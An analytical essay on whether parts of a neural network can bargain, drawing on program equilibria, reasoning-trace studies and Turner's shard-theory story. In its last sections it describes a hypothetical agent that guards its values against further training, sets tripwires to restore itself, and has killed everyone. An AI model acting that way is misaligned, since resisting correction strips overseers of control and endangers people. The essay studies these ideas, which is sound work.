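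The players commit themselves when they submit their programs. The programs don't bind themselves during play, when each compares two files and acts on the result. The players pass all three tests because they could have submitted something else, submission ended their freedom to choose, and each program can read what the other player submitted. Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did.

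A trained network seems to fit this description quite well, because its weights are as fixed as a submitted program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights among possible commitment devices. If two whole networks can commit through their weights, perhaps two parts of one network can too.

### What one part can read of another

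The equilibrium depends on each program's access to the other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) likewise links credible commitment in these games to inspecting the opponent's code. Subnetworks receive each other's activations, but not each other's weights. The maze-solving network has about 100 times as many weights as it has activations at the point where researchers altered the cheese channels, so a subnetwork with more than about 1 percent of the weights couldn't pass them all through that point.

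Perhaps parts of a network could cooperate without requiring identical code. That requirement is stricter than necessary, and it makes cooperation fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two people who write slightly different versions of Tennenholtz's program will end up defecting against each other. Later work has found three ways to relax the requirement.

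One method is for a program to defect unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, which is surprising because each seems to have to wait for the other. The method still requires access to the other program's code, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

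Another is to run the other program and see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program to overcome the fragility of exact copies. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates 10 percent of the time, so the defector averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

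A program can simulate another program that differs from it and is hard to understand, but one subnetwork can't run another on demand. To simulate a later part, an earlier part would need its own copy of that part's weights, and training would have to keep the copy accurate. If someone then changed the original, the copy would show only how the later part used to behave.

The third way needs only one number, a rough measure of how different the two programs are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives this measure and cooperates if it is below the program's own threshold. The programs differ only in their thresholds, and each program's reading of the difference includes a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers their program's threshold to 0.75, it will defect half the time, but the gap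 between the thresholds will make the other program defect a quarter of the time. The first player's average payoff is still exactly 2, so they gain nothing by lowering the threshold.

Training fits the parts of a network to each other, so each part might be said to hold information about the other in a similar way. But that information is in the weights and stays the same throughout the pass. It is like a difference reading that always shows the same number, and the paper proves that a game with such a reading has exactly the same equilibria as the original game.

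Duclaux and colleagues have a more general result about partial information. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then neither program can reward or punish what the other actually does, so programs that don't randomize can sustain only the outcomes that the players could have sustained without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Two parts in the same layer are in this position because neither receives any input from the other.

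When the parts are in different layers, the later part can read what the earlier one has produced, so the earlier part can't always change its behavior undetected. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, cooperation fails if even one part can't respond to the other's choice, and the earlier part's output can't depend on what the later part will do. If the earlier part cooperates, the later part gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. And if the later part is going to defect, the earlier part does better by defecting too.

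### Who chooses the program

That argument assumes that something selects each part's weights to serve that part's own payoff. In Tennenholtz's game, each player compares the programs they could submit and chooses the one that is best for them. Subnetworks don't choose their own weights. Training selects the weights of both parts together, and in the toy network it used a single reward for both.

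Training both parts on a shared reward can make cooperation easier, but it also makes commitment less necessary. If the network's reward is the sum of the two parts' payoffs, mutual cooperation earns 4, one-sided defection earns 3 and mutual defection earns 2. Training then favors cooperation from each part whatever the other does, without monitoring or threats between them. A dilemma between the parts exists only if something makes each part's weights depend on its own payoff at the other's expense.

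Shard theorists could answer that reinforcement might act like a player that submits a program on the shard's behalf, since getting juice is what strengthened the juice shard. But even then, the training process would have made the commitment before the pass began. During the pass, the shard would run a program it had not chosen, and its opponent couldn't read that program.

### Deals about the current output

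The lack of commitment matters less if the deal is only about what the network does now. Schelling held that a promise is necessary when an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. Once a forward pass has produced its probabilities, neither side can cheat, because the pass is over. Likewise, neither Ana nor Ben could cheat when the venue paid each of them directly.

However, one side can support a compromise in one layer and undo it in a later layer, before the output. In the earlier example of a gate that needs two inputs, the agreed plan of carrying the juice to the adult had a probability of about 0.91. Suppose a component of the juice side comes after the gate and adds 4 to the logit for going straight to the juice. This raises the probability of going straight to the juice to about 0.72 and lowers that of the agreed plan to 0.27.

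The simplest protection is to put the gate last. If no component can change the logits after the gate has acted, the deal takes effect without any component having to keep a promise. A gate in an earlier layer might also work if it shuts off the components that could undo the deal. Similarly, two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless.

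An agreement to leave a choice to chance is more secure within a forward pass than between people. Two people who agree to toss a coin may quarrel once they see the result. When two parts of a network settle on a lottery between plans, the random draw happens after both have finished, so the loser cannot object. A deal about a single output can therefore be quite secure. If bargaining within one pass is impossible, the lack of enforceable promises is probably not the reason.

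### Trades across situations

Many of the most useful deals involve more than one decision. Schelling describes two projects, each of which costs 3 and must be done by one person. Each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Taken separately, neither project is worth its cost to A, so B has to do both. If B can link them and credibly threaten to abandon both, B can offer to do one if A does the other. A then gains 4 at a cost of 3, and B's costs fall by half.

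The baby's two sides could make a similar trade. Suppose the juice side values getting its way at 0.90 in the morning and 0.30 in the evening, while the adult side values it at 0.30 in the morning and 0.90 in the evening. A side gets nothing when the other gets its way. If a coin toss settles each conflict, each side can expect a total of 0.60 over the day. If the juice side gets its way in the morning and the adult side in the evening, each gets 0.90.

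This deal depends on a promise, because by evening the juice side already has its 0.90 and would gain another 0.30 by taking the juice again. The adult side has a good reason to give way in the morning only if something will hold the juice side to its part.

In a network without memory, nothing inside the morning's pass can commit the evening's pass to a deal. The morning's activations, including any record of a deal, are gone by evening, and the new pass begins with only its own input and the same weights. A given evening input therefore produces the same probabilities whether the baby went to the juice or to the adult that morning. The juice side might still give way in the evening, but not in return for what happened earlier.

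Such a network could still look to an observer as though its sides were trading favors. Suppose each side adds five times its current stake to the logit of its preferred plan. In the morning, the juice side adds 4.5 and the adult side adds 1.5, so if these are the only two plans, the baby goes to the juice with a probability of about 95 percent. In the evening the numbers are reversed. The side with the higher stake usually prevails each time, but the network is only computing a weighted sum. An experimenter could distinguish this from a trade by forcing the baby to go to the adult in the morning and checking whether the juice side still gives way in the evening.

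Udell's hopes for human-value shards depend on deals of this second kind. A shard that cooperates now in exchange for a share of the future needs the other shards to keep the deal later, when they may no longer need its cooperation. The shards in one forward pass cannot bind a later pass unless the resulting action leaves something behind, such as a stored memory or a change to the network's weights.

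## What changes over many passes

When a network runs many times, earlier passes can affect later ones. A language model can read what it has already written, and training changes a network's weights between passes. In Turner's diamond story, the agent also eventually modifies itself. Each of these removes some, but not all, of the obstacles to bargaining.

### Offers in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word, or piece of a word, becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer can reach the first. If the baby were such a model, it could write a proposal to go to the juice, a refusal because this leaves the adult out, and a counterproposal to carry the juice over. The number of turns would no longer depend on the number of layers.

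Writing also makes a model of the other party much easier to find. If the text gives 0.30 as the lowest value the adult side will accept, an experimenter can change that number and see whether the next proposal changes.

Commitment is harder, even if the network can read its earlier notes. A note giving the adult side its turn this evening would preserve the terms of the trade, but the juice side would still gain 0.30 by ignoring the note. The note binds the network only if training has taught it to keep such promises, or if a separate program carries out whatever the model wrote, much as the venue paid both musicians directly.

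Two subnetworks that communicated through text would also have to share one output. Suppose the next word will be either "juice" or "adult", and the first subnetwork adds 2 to the logit for "juice" while the second adds 1.5 to the logit for "adult". The model then writes "juice" with a probability of about 0.62. Because the word is drawn at random from their combined scores, it isn't an offer from either subnetwork. For the first to send an offer of its own, something in the context would have to suppress the second while the offer was written, then reactivate it for the reply. A word such as "but" might do this, though it would have to do so fairly reliably.

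### Arguments in reasoning traces

Written reasoning often reads like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. They gave the same problems to ordinary chat models built from the same base models. Another language model then counted four behaviors in each reasoning trace (the written reasoning for a problem): asking and answering questions, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation.

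Kim and colleagues compared traces on the same problem and adjusted for length. QwQ-32B was 29 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to show conflict and 34 points more likely to show reconciliation. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in reconciliation was 19 points, and they do not list a difference in conflict.

Some traces appear to contain offers and refusals. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The model that read the trace identified seven perspectives, including one that came up with stylistic ideas and another that checked them against the original meaning. The checker objected to "deep-seated" because nothing in the original corresponded to it.

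The conversational style may also help the model reason. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found a direction in the activations that corresponds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". On 1,024 puzzles that involve reaching a target number by arithmetic, strengthening this direction raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent and made all four behaviors more frequent. Pushing the activations the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. The review *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes that some unknown internal process could be producing both the conversation and the better answers.

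Even so, the voices have nothing to bargain over in these puzzles. In one, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 works. If one voice suggests a calculation that comes to 31 and another rejects it, neither has given anything up, because both are looking for 32.

A training experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a small base model on these puzzles for 250 steps, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. Questions and conflicts became more common, but reconciliation hardly increased. They infer that the different approaches compete rather than combine. This makes sense for a puzzle with a right answer, because the model can drop an approach that has failed.

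To see bargaining in a trace, researchers would need problems in which the voices' goals conflict. They could give the model a choice like the baby's, improve what one side would get without a deal, and see whether the written agreement moves in that side's favor.

### Many voices and one writer

Such a negotiation would still be between voices in a text, and each voice might or might not correspond to a subnetwork. Kim and colleagues tested their judging model on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. This is good evidence that the model can tell speakers apart when there are several, but it would presumably also find several speakers in a play by a single author.

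Reasoning models averaged about 2.9 perspectives per trace, compared with 1.4 for the others, according to the review's estimate from a chart. The review suggests three explanations that fit the evidence. The model may repeat patterns of speech that it has learned are useful. It may contain internal representations of several reasoners that exchange ideas. Or it may combine hypotheses and strategies in some other way that happens to produce text resembling a conversation. Only the second explanation involves anything like separate parties. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

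Activations offer a more direct test. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) searched four models for eight reasoning roles, including a planner, a solver and a verifier. To find each role's direction, they had a model answer questions under a prompt that encouraged the role and under one that discouraged it, then took the difference between the average activations. They then checked whether the most active direction in each paragraph of a trace matched the role that another language model assigned to the text.

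The match was weak. On a scale where 1 means that the right direction always ranked highest, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.54, and random rankings scored 0.34. Ranking the roles by how common they were in general, without looking at the activations, did better in two of the four models. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to between 1.9 and 3.7 independent ones. The solver and the verifier were among the closest pairs, although one might expect a verifier that rejects a solver's work to be a separate party from the solver.

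Herrmann and colleagues could predict fairly well from these directions whether an answer would be correct, but random directions did about as well. They state that their term "polylogue" does not imply that a model contains discrete agents or voices. They took the roles from a theory of how people solve problems, so other roles might match the activations better.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. To extract a persona from a model, Ye, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a small set of examples of that persona, scored each weight by its size and by how active its input was, and removed all but the highest-scoring weights, without further training. On a test of power-seeking answers, one Llama model scored 51.5 percent after this pruning, compared with 41 percent when a prompt told it which persona to adopt.

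The sets of weights for opposite personality types were nearly the same. Introverts and extraverts differed by an average of 1.34 percent, and two other opposed types by only 0.75 percent. Some switches between similar types failed altogether. Two personas might count as two parties if each had its own weights, but these share almost all of theirs, so a conflict between them is not a conflict between separate parts of the network. The pruning also produces one persona at a time, so it doesn't show that two of them interact when the whole network runs.

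A role could still count as a party of some kind if it kept a stable ranking throughout a trace and its refusal changed what the model did. An experimenter could test the second condition by replacing a written refusal with an acceptance. A further problem is that a single network writes both roles and reads everything either has written. If the juice role's minimum appears anywhere in the text, the network can use it when it writes the adult role's offer. The roles would then be like the two sides of a chess game played by one person, where neither side can be wrong about what the other intends.

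Written reasoning supplies a communication channel, a record and possibly a model of the other party. But it does not make the subnetworks separate parties, and an agreement matters only if the model's action depends on the conclusion in the text.

### Bargains without foresight

Training can fit the parts of a network to each other without any text. *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, a well-known 1993 paper by the economist H. Peyton Young, describes how something similar could produce a bargain. Its players know little and don't plan ahead. In each round, a player from one population and a player from another try to divide a sum by naming their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Each player looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands and picks the demand that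 would have done best against them. Occasionally a player makes a mistake or tries something different.

Over time a custom forms, and mistakes determine how long it lasts. Suppose there is a population of Anas and one of Bens, who divide a surplus of 60. By custom the Anas get 40 and the Bens get 20, and everyone looks at 120 past demands. A few Bens then ask for 21 by mistake. If an Ana finds $i$ of these in her sample, she can keep asking for 40, which would have failed against those Bens, or ask for 39, which would always have worked. Asking for 39 is at least as good for her once

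$$40\left(1-\frac{i}{120}\right) \le 39$$

This holds when $i$ is 3 or more. A Ben who gets 20 needs more persuading and will settle for 19 only if at least 6 of the Anas in his sample asked for 41.

When mistakes are rare, three close together are much more likely than six, so the custom tends to shift toward the Bens. A side that gets $x$ gives way once mistakes make up $1/x$ of its sample, which is one in 40 for these Anas and one in 30 when both sides get 30. Any uneven division gives one side more than 30, and that side gives way at a smaller fraction. If the samples are large enough for these differences to change the whole number of mistakes needed, 30 each is the hardest division to dislodge. Young proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the custom that prevails almost all the time gets arbitrarily close to Nash's solution as mistakes become rarer and the possible demands get closer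 together. If the Anas' samples were twice as large as the Bens', it would take twice as many mistakes to move the Anas, and the lasting custom would be 40 for the Anas and 20 for the Bens.

This is tacit bargaining, though in a very minimal form. The players have separate interests, either can prevent a deal by demanding too much, and each player's sample is a rough model of what the other will allow. They don't need a channel for offers, and because their demands take effect at once, they don't need a way to commit themselves either.

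If the parts of a network were in a similar position, training might lead them to the same terms without any negotiation during a pass. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, even has access to something that Young's players lack. To decide how to change an early part of the network, it works out how the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, would respond to a slightly different output from that part. If $x$ is the early part's output, $y$ is the later part's, $L$ is the loss, and $x$ affects the loss only through $y$, then

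$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

The last factor measures how the later part would respond to a slightly different signal. This information isn't available to an early part during a forward pass unless that part contains a simulation of the later one. But the training procedure computes the factor after the pass and uses it to reduce the loss, regardless of how that affects the early part's terms.

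The comparison with Young's model fails because there is only one loss. Suppose two parts of a network output demands $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $(a+b-60)^2$, so training penalizes them only for missing a total of 60. If they start at 45 and 25, gradient descent lowers both equally until they reach 40 and 20. If they start at 25 and 45, they end at 20 and 40. They stay there because every division that adds up to 60 has zero loss. Random noise could move them from one such division to another, but it wouldn't favor 30 each.

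The Anas with 40 gave way more easily than the Bens with 20 because each Ana was protecting her own 40, whereas neither part of this network has anything of its own to protect. A different loss could reward an even split, but whoever wrote that loss would be setting the terms, as an arbitrator does.

Every reward adjusts the whole network. In the toy network, a reward for reaching the juice also lowered the adult weight by about 0.24. A shard theorist might still object that juice strengthens the juice shard and smiles strengthen the adult shard, so each shard could be said to have its own payoff. This objection has some merit, but the adult side's weight falls whether or not that is good for the adult side, and nothing in the adult side can block the update. In Young's model, by contrast, an Ana's success changes what a Ben demands only if a lower demand looks better for him.

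Two separate networks, each trained on its own reward, would be much closer to Young's populations. Within one network, training could still teach the baby to go to the juice in the morning and to the adult in the evening. The weights would preserve that arrangement from day to day, which a forward pass can't do. But the next update could undo the arrangement, and neither side could hold the other to it.

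### The values handshake

In Turner's story, the agent escapes this problem by taking control of its own updates. It has learned to predict which situations will activate which of its values, and how more training would change them. A plan that would make it care less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects such plans as long as it decides mainly on the basis of diamonds. Turner imagines it might limit how strongly each shard can activate, or set up tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift.

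By this stage the agent has shards for diamonds, power, reward, games and human approval. The diamond shard has several subshards, including one for acquiring diamonds and one for seeing them, and these can get in each other's way. When there are diamonds nearby, the seeing subshard may make the agent go and look at them and miss a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more diamonds from a distance. If the agent had acquired those first, it could still have gone to see the nearby ones.

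Turner argues that if the agent modified itself to stop undermining itself in this way, the change would be a Pareto improvement across its shards and subshards, meaning that at least one would be better off and none worse off. The agent removes one such conflict after another until its values settle into a single utility function, which is active in every situation and which the agent does not want to change. Turner calls this a values handshake, a term that usually refers to a merger between separate agents but here refers to one among the shards active within a single agent at the time.

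Self-modification would be a real commitment, because the agent could have left itself unchanged, the change removes options from its later passes, and an agent that understands its own workings could verify the change. Self-modification could even secure the trade between morning and evening. If the baby could rewrite its weights at breakfast, it could make sure it went to the adult in the evening, even though the juice side would by then prefer to take the juice again.

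The example of the 100 diamonds is less convincing as a negotiation because it involves no conflict. The acquiring subshard gains 100 diamonds, and the seeing subshard loses only a little time. Schelling set aside this kind of improvement before he turned to bargaining. A single planner could find it by comparing two schedules.

A small change would give the subshards something to bargain about. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone takes the nearby diamonds while the agent is acquiring the distant ones. The seeing subshard would then lose something by waiting, so the new order would be a Pareto improvement only if the agent compensated it, perhaps by putting some of the 100 new diamonds on display. Almost any number might leave both subshards better off than before. The bargaining problem is to choose one of these numbers, since the Pareto criterion doesn't rank 5 against 95.

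Turner expects conflicts over resources. In a later discussion of the story, he considered one shard that wants to make diamonds and another that wants to make staples. Both need materials and energy. He expected the final utility function to reflect gains from trade between them, since one kind of comet might be better suited to staples and another to diamonds, but he said the outcome might be different.

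### Whether the louder value wins

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that studies AI alignment, doubted that the diamond shard would survive this process intact. He argued that an agent's values after reflection depend heavily on how it resolves its internal conflicts. For example, most people could not bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or might decide that nearby people matter no more than they would in an abstract description.

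His other example is someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger than the unease, but that doesn't mean it will survive reflection. Similarly, the agent in the story would have many shards that are not about diamonds, and Soares saw no argument that reflection would lead it to favor diamonds.

Turner replied that there is a simple reason to expect the diamond value to last. If the agent judges plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to, it will not adopt a utility function that leads to few diamonds. He agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways and that the question needs more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. On the mocking example, he thought a value's loudness is some evidence that it will survive, but that it also has to be active across many situations, including while the agent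 reflects. An urge to mock people might disappear because it conflicts directly with other powerful values, but that doesn't mean any value could disappear for reasons nobody can understand.

Turner's argument works if the diamond shard already dominates the agent's decisions when the handshake takes place, but then the other shards have little to negotiate with. If no shard dominates, the result depends on how the shards reach an agreement, and no theory of coalitions explains that yet.

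Bargaining theory gives some support to Soares's point about loud and quiet values. In a weighted sum, a loud value has a large weight, so it usually prevails. In a bargain, a value's influence depends on what happens if it refuses to agree. A quiet doubt might therefore get very good terms if it could block the agent's self-modification, while a loud enthusiasm might get almost nothing if the other values could proceed without it.

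### Who does the negotiating

In Turner's story, the agent predicts how each shard will behave, notices that two of them interfere with each other, designs a better policy and carries out the change. One part of the agent, the planner, seems to do nearly all of this. The shards contribute preferences and influence the result by bidding for or against the plans the agent considers. This makes the planner look like an arbitrator, who doesn't need either side's consent.

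The planner could be closer to a mediator, who suggests terms that the parties can reject, than to an arbitrator, who imposes them. A mistake by the planner would show the difference. Suppose it predicts that the seeing subshard will lose nothing from a modification that would actually stop the agent from ever looking at diamonds. If the modification goes ahead, the planner was an arbitrator. If the subshard responds to the real consequences and can stop the change by itself, the shards have a veto and the outcome depends on their agreement. Turner writes only that shards bid, which leaves this open.

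One commenter on Turner's exchange with Soares expected the planner's side to win. He has an urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, but he doesn't think eating ice cream is fundamentally valuable, and when he reflects, he treats the urge as stray code to plan around. He thought the final utility function would mostly reflect the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as a shard for seeking power or doing science. The other shards would be treated as obstacles to the plan and would have no part in making it.

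This would count against Udell's hope that shards of human value could bargain for a share of the future. Turner's agent has a shard for human approval, but it is weak and activates mainly near people in situations like those of its early training. Only shards active at the time of the handshake take part in it, and by then the agent has carried out its plan to kill everyone, so no people are left to activate the approval shard.
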